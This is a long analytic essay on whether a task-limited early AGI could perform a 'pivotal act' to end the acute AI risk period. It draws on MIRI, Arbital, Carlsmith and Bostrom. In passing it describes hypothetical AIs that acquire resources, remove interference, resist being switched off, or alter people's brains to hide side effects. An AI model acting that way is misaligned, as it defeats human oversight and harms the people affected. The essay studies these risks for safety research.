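# Can bounded tasks by an early AGI end the period of acute AI risk?

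## What a task-limited AGI is meant to achieve

A task-limited AGI is a proposed artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would carry out particular jobs for its operators, stop when each was done, and have no long-term project of its own. Much of the thinking behind it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. People there mainly envisioned the first group to build AGI using it to make sure that nobody could later destroy the world with another one.

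AGI has no agreed definition. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give a common one, an AI that can do everything a human can do, but ask whether humans are that general. The argument about tasks needs only a looser definition, an AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that the leading AI companies openly say they want to build this. A superintelligence would far outdo any human in nearly every domain.

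Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, sets a much lower bar than giving a machine perfect human values, which is what people sometimes take alignment to mean. He would accept a powerful AGI that could carry out one decisive piece of engineering with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks even this is beyond present methods.

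### The danger from the next project

If one group builds an AGI and handles it with great care, that care protects the world only from the group's own system. Groups with less money and fewer chips still reach the same point later, because GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI models, are widely available and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Yudkowsky expects five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which MIRI published, he described the best case as a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors have AGI. He and Ngo spent much of the rest of the conversation on what those few could safely do.

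These are one man's estimates, and he does not derive them from data. But the argument requires only that the number of capable groups keeps growing and that one careless or hostile group is enough to cause a catastrophe. The research group AI Impacts includes a more general form of the second premise in its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which says that new technology may give small groups extreme destructive power without giving anyone else a matching defence. Yudkowsky thinks that if all the leading developers agreed to hold back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

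The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building or releasing a dangerous AI and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI (2017) made ending this period central to its published strategy, which it worked out backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody can yet describe such a future in much detail, so humanity would need a stable period in which to work that out and to solve alignment for fully autonomous systems. That stable period can't begin until the acute risk ends, because until then the next AI project might kill everybody. MIRI also expected irreversible decisions made under that kind of time pressure to go catastrophically wrong.

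MIRI thought that ending the period of acute risk would require a new technology, and that AGI would probably arrive before any other means of getting one. It also thought that if early AGI could be used safely at all, a careful project could use it to automate only "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks". MIRI called such a system a "minimal aligned AGI".

"Minimal" in that phrase refers to capabilities, as Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* after some readers took it as advice to do the minimum of alignment work. His reasoning was that every further ability developers have to align adds difficulty and another place for things to go wrong. He said they should still over-engineer the system for safety, so that it fails safely even if it turns out much smarter than they intended. He also explained that the strategy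 described the most plausible route to success, not a plan for MIRI to build AGI itself. As of 2017, MIRI did not believe that any existing project met its conditions, which included strong security, trustworthy command and a large enough lead to spend time on safety.

### Why a limited system

The older ambition was to build an AI that people could trust with open-ended goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a "sovereign", which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term ends, whereas a "genie" carries out orders one at a time. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai recalls arguing from 2004 onwards against MIRI's plan to build a sovereign, a world-altering "Friendly AI". One of Dai's objections was that a small team would have to settle hard questions of moral philosophy and then act on its answers on everyone's behalf.

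*Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, explains why a genie should be easier to build than a sovereign. Users can answer the system's questions before and during a job. The system needs only as much power as the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Describing one job may also be easier than describing everything people value. Even "cure cancer" is hard to specify, since the AI must not kill the patients or cause other harm on the way, but it is easier to specify than the whole of ethics. The entry estimates that these advantages reduce the difficulty only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

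One drawback of a genie, an AGI that carries out individual commands, is that its operators keep the power. They may be tempted to misuse it for as long as they use the genie, whereas the makers of a sovereign, an AGI that acts autonomously, face that temptation mainly while they are building it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in comments on the entry that the gain was real. He argued that an AI that has to consult people on every medium-term or long-term decision will soon become impractical, and that an AI that can carry out instructions sensibly must already be good at predicting what its users would want. Yudkowsky replied that getting a cautious AI to make a burrito seemed much easier than getting it to predict everything people would think about the long-run effects of AI burrito-making on society. Neither persuaded the other. They disagreed about how well a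 learning system can predict human judgement and how bad its mistakes would be.

### What makes a task bounded

A bounded task has a defined end, limited resources and limited permitted effects on the world. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* states the first two conditions more technically, requiring that an AI be able to satisfy the goal as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space for a limited time with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" does not meet this requirement because more effort always yields more paperclips.

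Even a task that seems simple, such as filling a cauldron with water, can go wrong. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to do it, and the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose Mickey had scored the result with a utility function *U*, equal to 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. The goal would then be limited to one place, have a deadline, and reach its maximum score with a few buckets of water.

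It is still unbounded if the broomstick maximises expected utility. Such an agent picks whichever plan makes a full cauldron most probable, and that probability never gets to exactly 1, since its camera may be faulty or its memory corrupt. Say that it is 99.9 percent sure. One more bucket might make it 99.91 percent sure, and a second camera 99.95. There can be an endless series of plans π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each costing more effort than the last and each very slightly better:

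E[*U* | π₁] < E[*U* | π₂] < E[*U* | π₃] < …

Here E[*U* | π] is the utility the agent expects if it follows plan π. The fix is to change the agent's decision rule so that it accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. It can then find such a plan, carry it out and do no more.

Even then, the rule permits harmful plans, such as flooding the workshop to fill the cauldron, or filling it neatly and destroying the world soon afterwards. Limits on effort and side effects must be added separately. The rule is also unstable. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* notes that an agent that accepts any good-enough plan might turn itself into a maximiser, because that is also a good-enough plan.

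A more ambitious task in the same entry is to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The job is enormous but finite, and most of the difficulty lies in getting the AI to do *only* that. It must not paint everything in sight to cover anything that might count as a car. It must not use poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or run over people in its way. If it builds tiny machines to do the painting, they must not keep copying themselves afterwards, and the "abort" button has to stop them as well as the AI. The AI should ask before it develops new technology or takes control of more resources.

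A general instruction to keep side effects small might replace many of these prohibitions. But an AI could obey it in bad ways too, for instance by altering people's brains so that nobody notices the pink cars. The entry treats the whole list as research still to do.

Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* gives two reasons why restricting what the AI is *able* to do is not a simple solution. First, more resources and intelligence help with almost any goal, so a tendency to acquire them can arise throughout a system, and developers would have to suppress it everywhere. Second, an AI can often use the general skills its developers gave it to derive a specific skill they left out.

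### Pivotal acts and the deck of cards

Even a perfectly bounded task can't end the acute risk period if it changes too little. A task that changes enough is called "pivotal". Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, people use the term for a single deliberate act, usually done with a powerful AI, that ends the acute risk period or drastically raises the chance of surviving it.

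The entry calls this a guarded definition, one to apply strictly because people will want to stretch it. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety. A researcher who wants to write about driverless cars and unemployed truckers can argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if each link is sound, truckers' jobs are one small influence among very many on relations between countries, and the paper would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Yudkowsky's test is whether the act substantially changes the overall situation by itself or only adds a little to the many other things that do good.

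By that test, curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal. A participant in MIRI's internal discussions, commenting under Wei Dai's post, remembers suggesting that an AI could make billions of dollars and being told that the act had to be much bigger. The entry also lists proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as not pivotal, because a proof does not solve the alignment problem. A world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies counts as borderline.

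The entry explains the idea with a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary, such as chess programs and voice assistants, but some are aces, which represent superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. Customer demand for voice assistants instead of AGI is therefore not reassuring, because a company that sells assistants does nothing to stop the dealing.

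A card that raised the share of red among the remaining aces from 10 percent to 90 percent would be pivotal, even though the game would continue. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that makes fast-running copies of human researchers, who then have time to solve alignment. A joker that kept every ace from ever appearing would certainly matter, whether or not it was good. A card that slowed the dealing by 1 percent would not be pivotal, and neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 percent to 51 percent, though the entry calls the second change highly desirable.

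That last case is the weak point of the picture. The entry gives no threshold between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty, and fifty cards worth one point each would together transform anybody's prospects. A commenter on Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) similarly objected that the term artificially divides a continuous range of actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones. The commenter pointed out that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection, and seldom with one grand intervention. Raemon replied that people who reject the idea should drop the term rather than dilute it, for instance by applying it to a mere delay of some years.

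"Pivotal" at first covered catastrophes too, so an AI that killed everyone would have been a pivotal event. Researchers found that they lacked a clear word for actions that lead to good outcomes, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal" only in that sense.

Raemon dates the Arbital write-up to 2015. The strategy MIRI published in 2017 relied on the same idea but didn't use the term, which became widespread only with the conversations of 2021. MIRI has since moved its main effort to policy, and in 2025 it was calling for international coordination to stop the race to superintelligence.

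For anyone who still hopes to use a limited AI, the central question, as posed on Arbital, is which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if the AI could do that act and not certain other things. A system that does nothing useful is easy to make safe, but most acts that matter seem to require general intelligence, and many worthwhile goals are hard to specify without bringing in a lot of human values. Yudkowsky came to believe that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal. To show otherwise, someone has to name a task and show that doing it perfectly would be enough to stop the next project from causing a catastrophe, and that developers can bound the task so that an AI able to do it does little else.

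## Buying time and ending the risk as two standards of success

A task can succeed by buying time, which means delaying the day somebody builds a dangerous AI, or by ending the risk, which means that no such AI will ever cause a catastrophe. Some tasks would do only one of these. An AI that shut down every large data centre for five years would buy time, but the danger would return when the data centres reopened. An AI that completely solved alignment, in a way cheap enough for every developer to adopt, would end the risk from misaligned AI without delaying anyone.

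### A model of yearly risk

Statisticians who study survival times use a formula that makes the difference easier to see. Let λ(t) be the hazard rate, meaning the yearly risk of catastrophe at time *t* in a world that has survived until then. The chance of surviving from now until time *T* is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. It is the area under the curve on a graph of the hazard rate against time, and the chance of survival depends only on this total. At a constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year, the chance of the catastrophe in any given year is about 9.5 percent.

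The numbers in these four cases are invented, and nobody has measured real ones.

| Invented case | Area under the curve | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year for ten years | 1.0 | 37% |
| Five-year halt without risk, then 10% a year for ten years | 1.0 | 37% |
| Five-year halt without risk, then 4% a year for ten years | 0.4 | 67% |
| No halt: 10% in the first year, then 0.1% a year for nine years | 0.109 | 90% |

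By this measure the bare halt achieves nothing, because everyone gets five more years of life but the same dangerous decade follows. The value of a delay depends on how people use it. In the third case they use the halt for safety work that cuts the later risk to 4 percent a year, and their chance of survival nearly doubles. In the last case a task nearly removes the risk after one dangerous year, which improves their chance more than the halt and safety work combined.

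Counting only ten years of danger makes the third case look better than it is. If the 4 percent risk continued, the chance of survival would be back to 37 percent after 25 years. At 0.1 percent a year, that would take about 900 years. Any constant risk, however small, eventually brings the chance of survival close to zero, so ending the risk for good would require a hazard rate that keeps falling towards zero. Ending the acute risk period requires only that the rate be low enough, for long enough, that people can do the rest of the work without hurrying.

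### Risks that build up and risks taken once

A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving into a new situation and generally does not grow if the move takes longer. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

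Early AGI seems to pose both state risk and transition risk. As long as several projects can each cause a catastrophe, the world faces a state risk that rises with every new project. The eventual decision to build a superintelligence brings a transition risk, which even a group with no rivals would face. A transition can also create a lasting state risk, as the invention of nuclear weapons did.

Suppose that *m* is the state risk per year while people wait, and *p(T)* is the chance that a transition at time *T* goes wrong. The chance of a good outcome is then

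exp(−∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt) × (1 − p(T))

Waiting another year makes it less likely that anyone reaches the transition, but safety research may make the transition safer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage growth in 1 − *p*, the chance of a safe transition, is greater than *m*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits a rule of this kind to a 2021 model by Binder. With invented numbers again, if *p* is 50 percent and *m* is 0.1 percent a year, waiting five years without reducing *p* lowers the chance of a good outcome from 50 percent to 49.8 percent. If research lowers *p* to 40 percent in that time, the chance rises to 59.7 percent.

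The right length of wait therefore depends on *m*, and people disagree about what it should include. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and includes their ordinary deaths in *m*. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, which makes *m* 2.5 percent a year, and that a successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. The best delay is then usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety work progresses at a rate between moderate and slow, because very fast work needs only a short wait and very slow work achieves little during a long one. Bostrom adds that the calculation does not by itself support any particular policy.

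Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, thinks that 2.5 percent is too high. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he points out that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 percent. He also gives a lot of weight to future generations. For them, the main danger of waiting is some other existential catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and he puts the chance of that at 0.1 percent a year. On these figures, a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy for some years, though maybe not for decades.

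The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study a working AGI instead of its predecessors. He imagines progress being fastest for some weeks or months, staying fast for about a year and then slowing. The post *Slowing AI* also argues that time is more valuable late in AI development, and warns against wasting it early. For example, a temporary ban on training runs above a certain size would let weaker labs catch up, leaving the leaders less room to slow down later. If this is right, a task done by an early AGI would buy time when it is most valuable.

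### Whether delay should count

Raemon objected to calling a mere delay of some years a pivotal act. Raemon had told some of the people who used the term this way that they would also need a way to turn those years into a good outcome, which they seemed not to have thought of.

One reader replied that a short delay can still be pivotal if it comes with a plan that works in the time available. If the plan will succeed provided that humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, six years is enough. But the reader preferred acts that let people wait as long as they need, because forecasts that a very new technology will be ready within a set number of years are often wrong.

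Others want the delay even without a finished second plan. In July 2026 the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027* proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group and former OpenAI researcher, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings.

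Raemon is right about delay alone, which gains nothing in the invented example. But a standard that gave delay no credit would also rule out the halt that raises the chance of survival from 37 to 67 percent, because a risk of 4 percent a year remains. It seems better to judge a delaying task together with what people will do during the delay, and to ask for evidence that they can do it in time.

### Carlsmith's security factors and waystations

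In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith suggests a way of thinking that gives credit for delay without making it the goal. He describes each developer by two levels. Its capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built so far, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. Developers avoid disaster by keeping the frontier inside the range. Whether they manage this depends on three "security factors":

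- Safety progress extends the range.
- Risk evaluation shows developers where the range ends and how close they are to it.
- Capability restraint keeps the frontier from moving past that point.

He compares the problem to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry a slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak torch, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime. Standing still gets the explorers no further into the cave, but without that ability they will walk into the slime.

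A bounded task could help with any of the three. It would not have to bring superintelligence within the safety range by itself, because Carlsmith's strategy uses "waystations", intermediate goals that should make the rest of the route much easier. His examples include a global pause, AI systems that do alignment research, human researchers with enhanced minds, a way to verify formally that an AI is safe, and far better forecasts of AI risk. Further steps would still be needed after reaching any of them. He would also accept, if necessary, an outcome in which humanity keeps control but gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligence.

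Carlsmith regards the search for a pivotal act as one version of this strategy, in which developers first get a useful AI and then use it to save the world. He objects that people who talk about pivotal acts often assume catastrophe is the default outcome, which he does not take for granted. He also thinks that looking for single acts can mislead people about what kind of improvement they need and how hard it will be to get.

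A reader of the essay proposed the word "endgame" for a situation in which AI no longer poses any significant existential risk, or at least won't for as long as people need to plan the future carefully. Only some waystations are endgames. The distinction is useful because the three factors alone set no minimum. Almost any safety project extends the safety range a little, just as the paper on unemployed truckers might improve international relations a little. Carlsmith's condition is that the rest of the route must become much easier. This excludes most such projects, but people still have to judge how much easier is enough.

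Restraint can also wear out while people are relying on it. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every 8 months. If the leaders stop, a rival with a fraction *f* of their computing power draws level after roughly

8 × log₂(1/f) months

A rival with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would need about 27 months, and one with a hundredth about 53. The estimate of 8 months has a range of 5 to 14, so the first rival might need anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years. Research would probably slow during a pause, but AI systems that do AI research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years, but that progress in algorithms might defeat a pause of several decades. A task that restricted hardware but not algorithms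 would have the same weakness.

### Pressure inside the leading project

All of this assumes that the people who gain time will use it. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Thomas Cederborg argues that they might not, even if they have no rivals left.

Cederborg describes a scenario with almost everything a supporter of the plan could want. A group of people with artificially enhanced intelligence launches a limited AI, which copies their minds into computers and gives them unlimited time to work. No rival project can threaten them. Everyone stays calm and sane, and any later AI will pursue exactly the goal its makers choose. A majority of the group can vote to launch a fully autonomous AI, called a sovereign, or to take away the votes of members whose enhancement has gone wrong. A popular design for the sovereign already exists, and the group intends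 to study it for a long time before deciding.

The group has been enhancing itself in stages, testing each new method on a quarter of its members. The most recently enhanced members, who are now the cleverest, realise that the latest method has changed their values. If the others find out, they may vote to exclude the members with changed values. Those members would then lose any say over how the sovereign settles disagreements, who can switch it off, and whatever only they care about. So they have a reason to push for an immediate launch, and they are probably very persuasive. They could honestly argue that waiting is dangerous, since the next round of enhancement might produce a powerful mind with alien values.

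A hurried launch is dangerous because the design may have a flaw that nobody has found. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. This version would have given extra influence over the AI to people who value hurting others for its own sake. It was fairly prominent, yet the problem went unnoticed for years. Being good at building an AI that pursues a chosen goal does not make someone good at finding flaws in the goal, just as the engineers who put a man on the moon had no special ability to predict the project's effects on society.

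Some of the replies were about the term "pivotal act". One commenter objected that an act that does not buy ample time is not pivotal. Another cited Arbital's example of fast-running copies of human researchers, which counts as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail to solve alignment. Cederborg removed the term from the post's title. A further comment was that people may be unable to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal.

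A more serious problem is how likely the story is. Cederborg accepts that every added detail makes it less probable, that the newest members might confess, and that enhanced minds might be excellent at finding flaws. Cederborg replies that anyone who thinks the study of AI goals can safely wait has to rule out every scenario of this type, so one plausible scenario is enough to refute them. That argument works against a claim of complete safety, but it doesn't show how often a group without rivals would rush.

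Cederborg's second scenario is much simpler. An ordinary population controls the limited AI, and launching a sovereign requires a two-thirds vote in a referendum. One side has the votes today, but ordinary political change is shrinking its majority every year. It may decide to launch its preferred design while it still can. Governments often hurry measures through for the same reason before an election they expect to lose.

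In the formula, removing all rivals brings *m* close to zero but leaves *p* unchanged, because the transition comes before anyone has done the work that would lower *p*. A fixed waiting period, enforced by the limited AI, would prevent an early launch. But somebody would have to choose its length before knowing how long the research will take, and factions would fight over that choice too.

### What happens when a pause ends

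Critics of pauses also worry about "overhang", a stock of unused computing power and ideas that builds up while AI development stands still. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can use all the new hardware at once, and capabilities jump.

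Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could do harm. He adds that people would reach the jump without having learned to live with weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control it. *We're Not Ready*, a post on pauses and safety policies, describes a ban that covers only large training runs and leaves developers free to improve algorithms and build more chips. When such a ban ended, progress might be much faster than usual and the international race more intense.

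An overhang can make a halt lower the chance of survival. Suppose, in the invented example, that it doubles the yearly risk for the first three years after the five-year halt. If people did no safety work during the halt, the chance of survival falls from 37 percent to 27 percent. If their work lowered the underlying risk from 10 percent a year to 4 percent, the chance of survival instead rises to 59 percent. The halt leaves the chance of survival unchanged if the work lowers the underlying risk to about 7.7 percent a year.

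The size of the jump to expect is disputed. *Cruxes for overhang*, another AI Impacts essay, compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, labs resume their old rate of progress, and in the other they catch up with where they would have been. The essay expects something in between. Full catch-up is unlikely because labs learn from each step, and an idle lab misses that experience. AI Impacts gives the example of a training run of 10²⁸ operations, which will go better if the same lab did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that a pause would probably hold back several inputs to AI, including chip production. A sharp jump would be more likely if only one input had stopped while the others continued as before.

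Heninger looked for past cases in which progress stopped for outside reasons and then resumed faster than before, and found only one, the land speed record. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which began a period of rapid improvement. Few people have ever spent much money on the record, and Heninger suggests that somebody might have used a jet engine sooner if the technology had been more important. His search is some evidence that overhangs are rare, but it is weak evidence about AI, since few technologies have ever faced a worldwide ban on progress while their main ingredient kept getting cheaper.

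The size of the jump also depends on how the pause ends. AI Impacts suggests a gradually rising ceiling on training runs, or safety tests during each run, instead of a ban that ends on a fixed date. Carlsmith likewise wants restraint to continue, with developers meeting a safety standard at each new level of capability before they go on to the next. An AI that does one job and then stops could not run such a system for years, so its operators would need institutions ready to take over when it finished.

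## The argument that no safe task is strong enough

Yudkowsky argues that no task is both safe enough and strong enough in items 5, 6, 7 and 9 of *AGI Ruin*, which overlap a good deal. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Within months or years of the first AGI that could destroy the world, other groups will be able to build one too. At least one of them will cause a catastrophe unless something stops it.
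2. A safe AI does not stop the other groups merely by being safe. Somebody has to use it for a task that does.
3. People cannot do such a task today, because the groups they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and would resist.
4. An AI that succeeds where people fail must be able to work out things that people could not. An AI with that ability is not safe just because it is weak.
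5. So no task is both strong enough to stop the other groups and easy enough for a weak AI.
6. So whoever does the task must run an AI that could kill everybody, and must rely on its design to prevent this.

Yudkowsky argues that safety alone is not enough. A sponge is very safe, he says, but making one would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory, his stock example of a careless competitor, from destroying the world when it catches up six months later. He compares an AI that could prevent this to the core of a nuclear reactor, which is dangerous but does not melt down as long as engineers keep it in the right condition.

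These steps do not show that an AGI can't do the task safely. Someone could accept all six and still expect a careful developer to build an AI that could kill everyone but doesn't. To rule that out, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that developers will not learn to design such a system in time. He argues for this premise in much of the rest of *AGI Ruin*.

### The three conditions

Item 7 ends with "There are no pivotal weak acts." Such an act would have to meet three conditions. The AI must be passively safe, meaning too weak to do great harm whatever it is trying to do. The act must stop every other AGI from destroying the world. And people must not already be able to do it without the AI.

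Many suggestions are safe but do too little. One of Yudkowsky's examples is to improve public debate by having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He thinks this would be a fine thing to do, but it would not stop Facebook from building a dangerous AGI, or stop an open-source project that might do the same a year after somebody had stopped Facebook.

Yudkowsky is less clear about how long the act must hold the others back. In different items he writes of preventing destruction six months, one year, two years or three years later. Stopping every project for eighteen months would be enough by the first two figures but not the last two.

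The condition that people can't already do the act makes sense as a reply to those who want to wait for AGI and then use it. It is otherwise odd, because meeting it makes an act neither safer nor more useful, and it would be excellent news if people could end the acute risk period without any AI. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that if ending the period did not require superintelligence, people could do it now, but that as far as he could tell no such act existed.

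### Two thresholds

For any task *t*, let *N(t)* be the least capability that suffices for it, and let *S(t)* be the greatest capability that developers can safely run on it. An AGI can do the task safely only if

N(t) ≤ S(t)

Now let *W* be the greatest capability that is passively safe. A system at or below *W* can't do great harm on any task, so *S(t)* is never lower than *W*. Item 7 amounts to the claim that, for every strategically sufficient task that people can't do already,

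N(t) > W

The stronger claim, that every such task is too dangerous to give to an AI, is

N(t) > S(t)

The stronger claim does not follow from item 7 alone. The difference between *S(t)* and *W* is what safety by design adds, for example through training, confinement and monitoring. Suppose, on an invented scale, that *W* is 40 and the easiest sufficient task needs 60. Item 7 is then true however much good design adds. If design adds 10 points, an AI still cannot do the task safely, but if it adds 25, an AI can do so with 5 points to spare.

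Yudkowsky thinks *S(t)* varies between tasks. He told Ngo that if humanity survived at all, he hoped it would be by using a superintelligence only to engineer very small machines. He considered this lethally dangerous, but less so than having it write AI code or model human psychology in detail. He expected the first workable safety scheme to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about any dangerous subject that the job did not absolutely require. The rest would be letting it think about one such subject without coming up with a plan that kills people.

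Two things are too simple in this picture. Capability is not really one number, and whether an AI can have the useful abilities without the dangerous ones is a large question in itself. "Safely" also has to mean some tolerable chance of disaster. Say that the chance of catastrophe is *r* if nobody attempts the task and *r′* once the task has succeeded, and that the attempt itself ends in catastrophe with probability *q* and otherwise succeeds. The attempt improves the odds if

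q + (1 − q) × r′ < r

If *r* is 90 percent and *r′* is 10 percent, the attempt is worthwhile when *q* is below about 89 percent. If *r* is instead 20 percent, *q* has to be below about 11 percent. Yudkowsky can therefore accept very poor odds, because he expects catastrophe by default. Carlsmith doesn't expect it and should demand far better odds. The more hopeful people are about a world without a pivotal act, the lower their *S(t)* should be, and the more tasks they should consider too dangerous to try.

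### Whether design can close the gap

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard version of the argument for doom, with explicit premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger wrote one in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, but warned that people's actual reasons for expecting ruin are an accumulation of evidence, not a neat deduction. His argument is about "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do.

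Bensinger's main premises are that such systems will want to kill everyone if they can, unless they value human survival for its own sake; that they will not value it; and that developers will soon make them capable enough to succeed. He holds each only "as a strong default, absent alignment breakthroughs", but adds that breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to arrive first.

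Two of Bensinger's supporting claims are about tasks. He thinks it would be very difficult to remove dangerous tendencies from any AI capable of a pivotal act without giving it good values. The developer would also have to make the AI want to do the operators' task, and he does not expect anyone to manage that safely with one of the first STEM-level systems. Together, these claims form the premise missing from Yudkowsky's six steps.

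Bensinger argues, in part, that the danger comes from the difficulty of the task. Almost any plan that is ambitious enough works better if the AI keeps running, gathers resources and removes whatever might interfere, so he expects plans that push the world into a hard-to-reach state to be dangerous by default. He also thinks a pivotal act would require new science. To do new science, an AI has to direct its thinking very precisely at the problem, and he doubts that developers can make it that strategic about its thoughts without also making it strategic about the outside world.

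He also lists attempts at a solution that have gone badly. MIRI looked for a mathematical description of an agent that would let people switch it off but wouldn't try to make them do so, and failed to find a coherent one. Training an AI to stop whenever its thoughts approach a dangerous topic is also difficult, because nobody can specify in advance which topics are dangerous, and in realistic problems they are mixed up with the useful ones.

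Yudkowsky adds that developers can practise safely only on systems at or below *W*. What they learn there has to work on the first serious attempt at *N(t)*, where one mistake may kill everybody. A large gap between *W* and *N(t)* therefore means that design has more to add and that the developers' experience is less useful for working out how to add it.

These arguments support a forecast about research, but they don't prove that no safe task could be strong enough. Yudkowsky accepts this, and thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook of simple, reliable methods from a hundred years in the future. So the stronger claim is that *S(t)* will stay below *N(t)* for as long as it matters, and anything that gave researchers more time would weaken it.

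The behaviour of present AI systems is some evidence against the forecast. One reader who reread *AGI Ruin* in 2026 pointed out that AI agents already accept changes to their instructions halfway through a job without resisting. Another replied that these systems may not yet pursue goals consistently enough for the problem to appear. Both could be right, because the agents' behaviour is a reason to raise our estimate of what design can do with today's systems, but much weaker evidence about a system that could stop every rival in the world.

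### What a failed search can show

Yudkowsky writes that pivotal weak acts remain unknown, and "not for want of people looking". A failed search is evidence, but its strength depends on the search. Suppose that *p* is the chance, before anyone looks, that such an act exists, and *d* is the chance that people would have found it and made it public if it did. After a search that turns up nothing, the chance that one exists is

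p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If *p* starts at 50 percent and *d* is 90 percent, the chance falls to about 9 percent. If *d* is only 30 percent, the chance falls to about 41 percent, so the search is weak evidence.

There are reasons to think that *d* was low in 2022. The post *the thing where it keeps being literally him doing this stuff* complains that effective altruists and rationalists, the two communities most concerned with the problem, went years without thinking about pivotal acts. Most of them would have agreed that if many groups deployed AGI, at least one would destroy the world, but they did not draw the obvious conclusion that one of the first groups would need a fast way to stop the technology from spreading.

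People may also keep their ideas to themselves. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had in mind an act that would be easier to align an AI to perform than melting every GPU, but that it was also too far outside acceptable politics, and he did not name it. That act would still need a powerful AI, so it is not a counterexample, but it does show that public lists are incomplete. One sympathetic reader of *AGI Ruin* wrote that they would never publish a workable idea, and so did not regard the lack of published ideas as especially strong evidence that none exist.

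Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On AGI Ruin* is that the only *known* pivotal acts require a powerful AGI. This is easier to defend than Yudkowsky's flat statement that no pivotal act is possible without one. Yudkowsky supports the stronger claim with a separate argument, that changing the world enough to prevent every future AGI takes a great deal of power and that nothing so powerful is harmless. That argument, if sound, would explain why the search for a safe pivotal act has failed, but if it is wrong, several years of patchy searching can't establish that none exists.

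### Work that people could do but have not done

A commenter on *AGI Ruin* made the same argument more briefly, saying that an AI that is safe without being aligned must be too weak to do anything a committed group of people couldn't do without it. So if somebody can name a weak act that would work, people should be able to do it themselves.

But people fail to do things for many reasons besides a lack of intelligence, including a lack of time. Suppose a task would take one skilled person 10,000 years of routine work. A thousand people would need ten years, by which time other groups might have built their own AGIs. If many copies of a modest AI could do the work in a few months, the task could be finished in time without the AI understanding anything that people do not.

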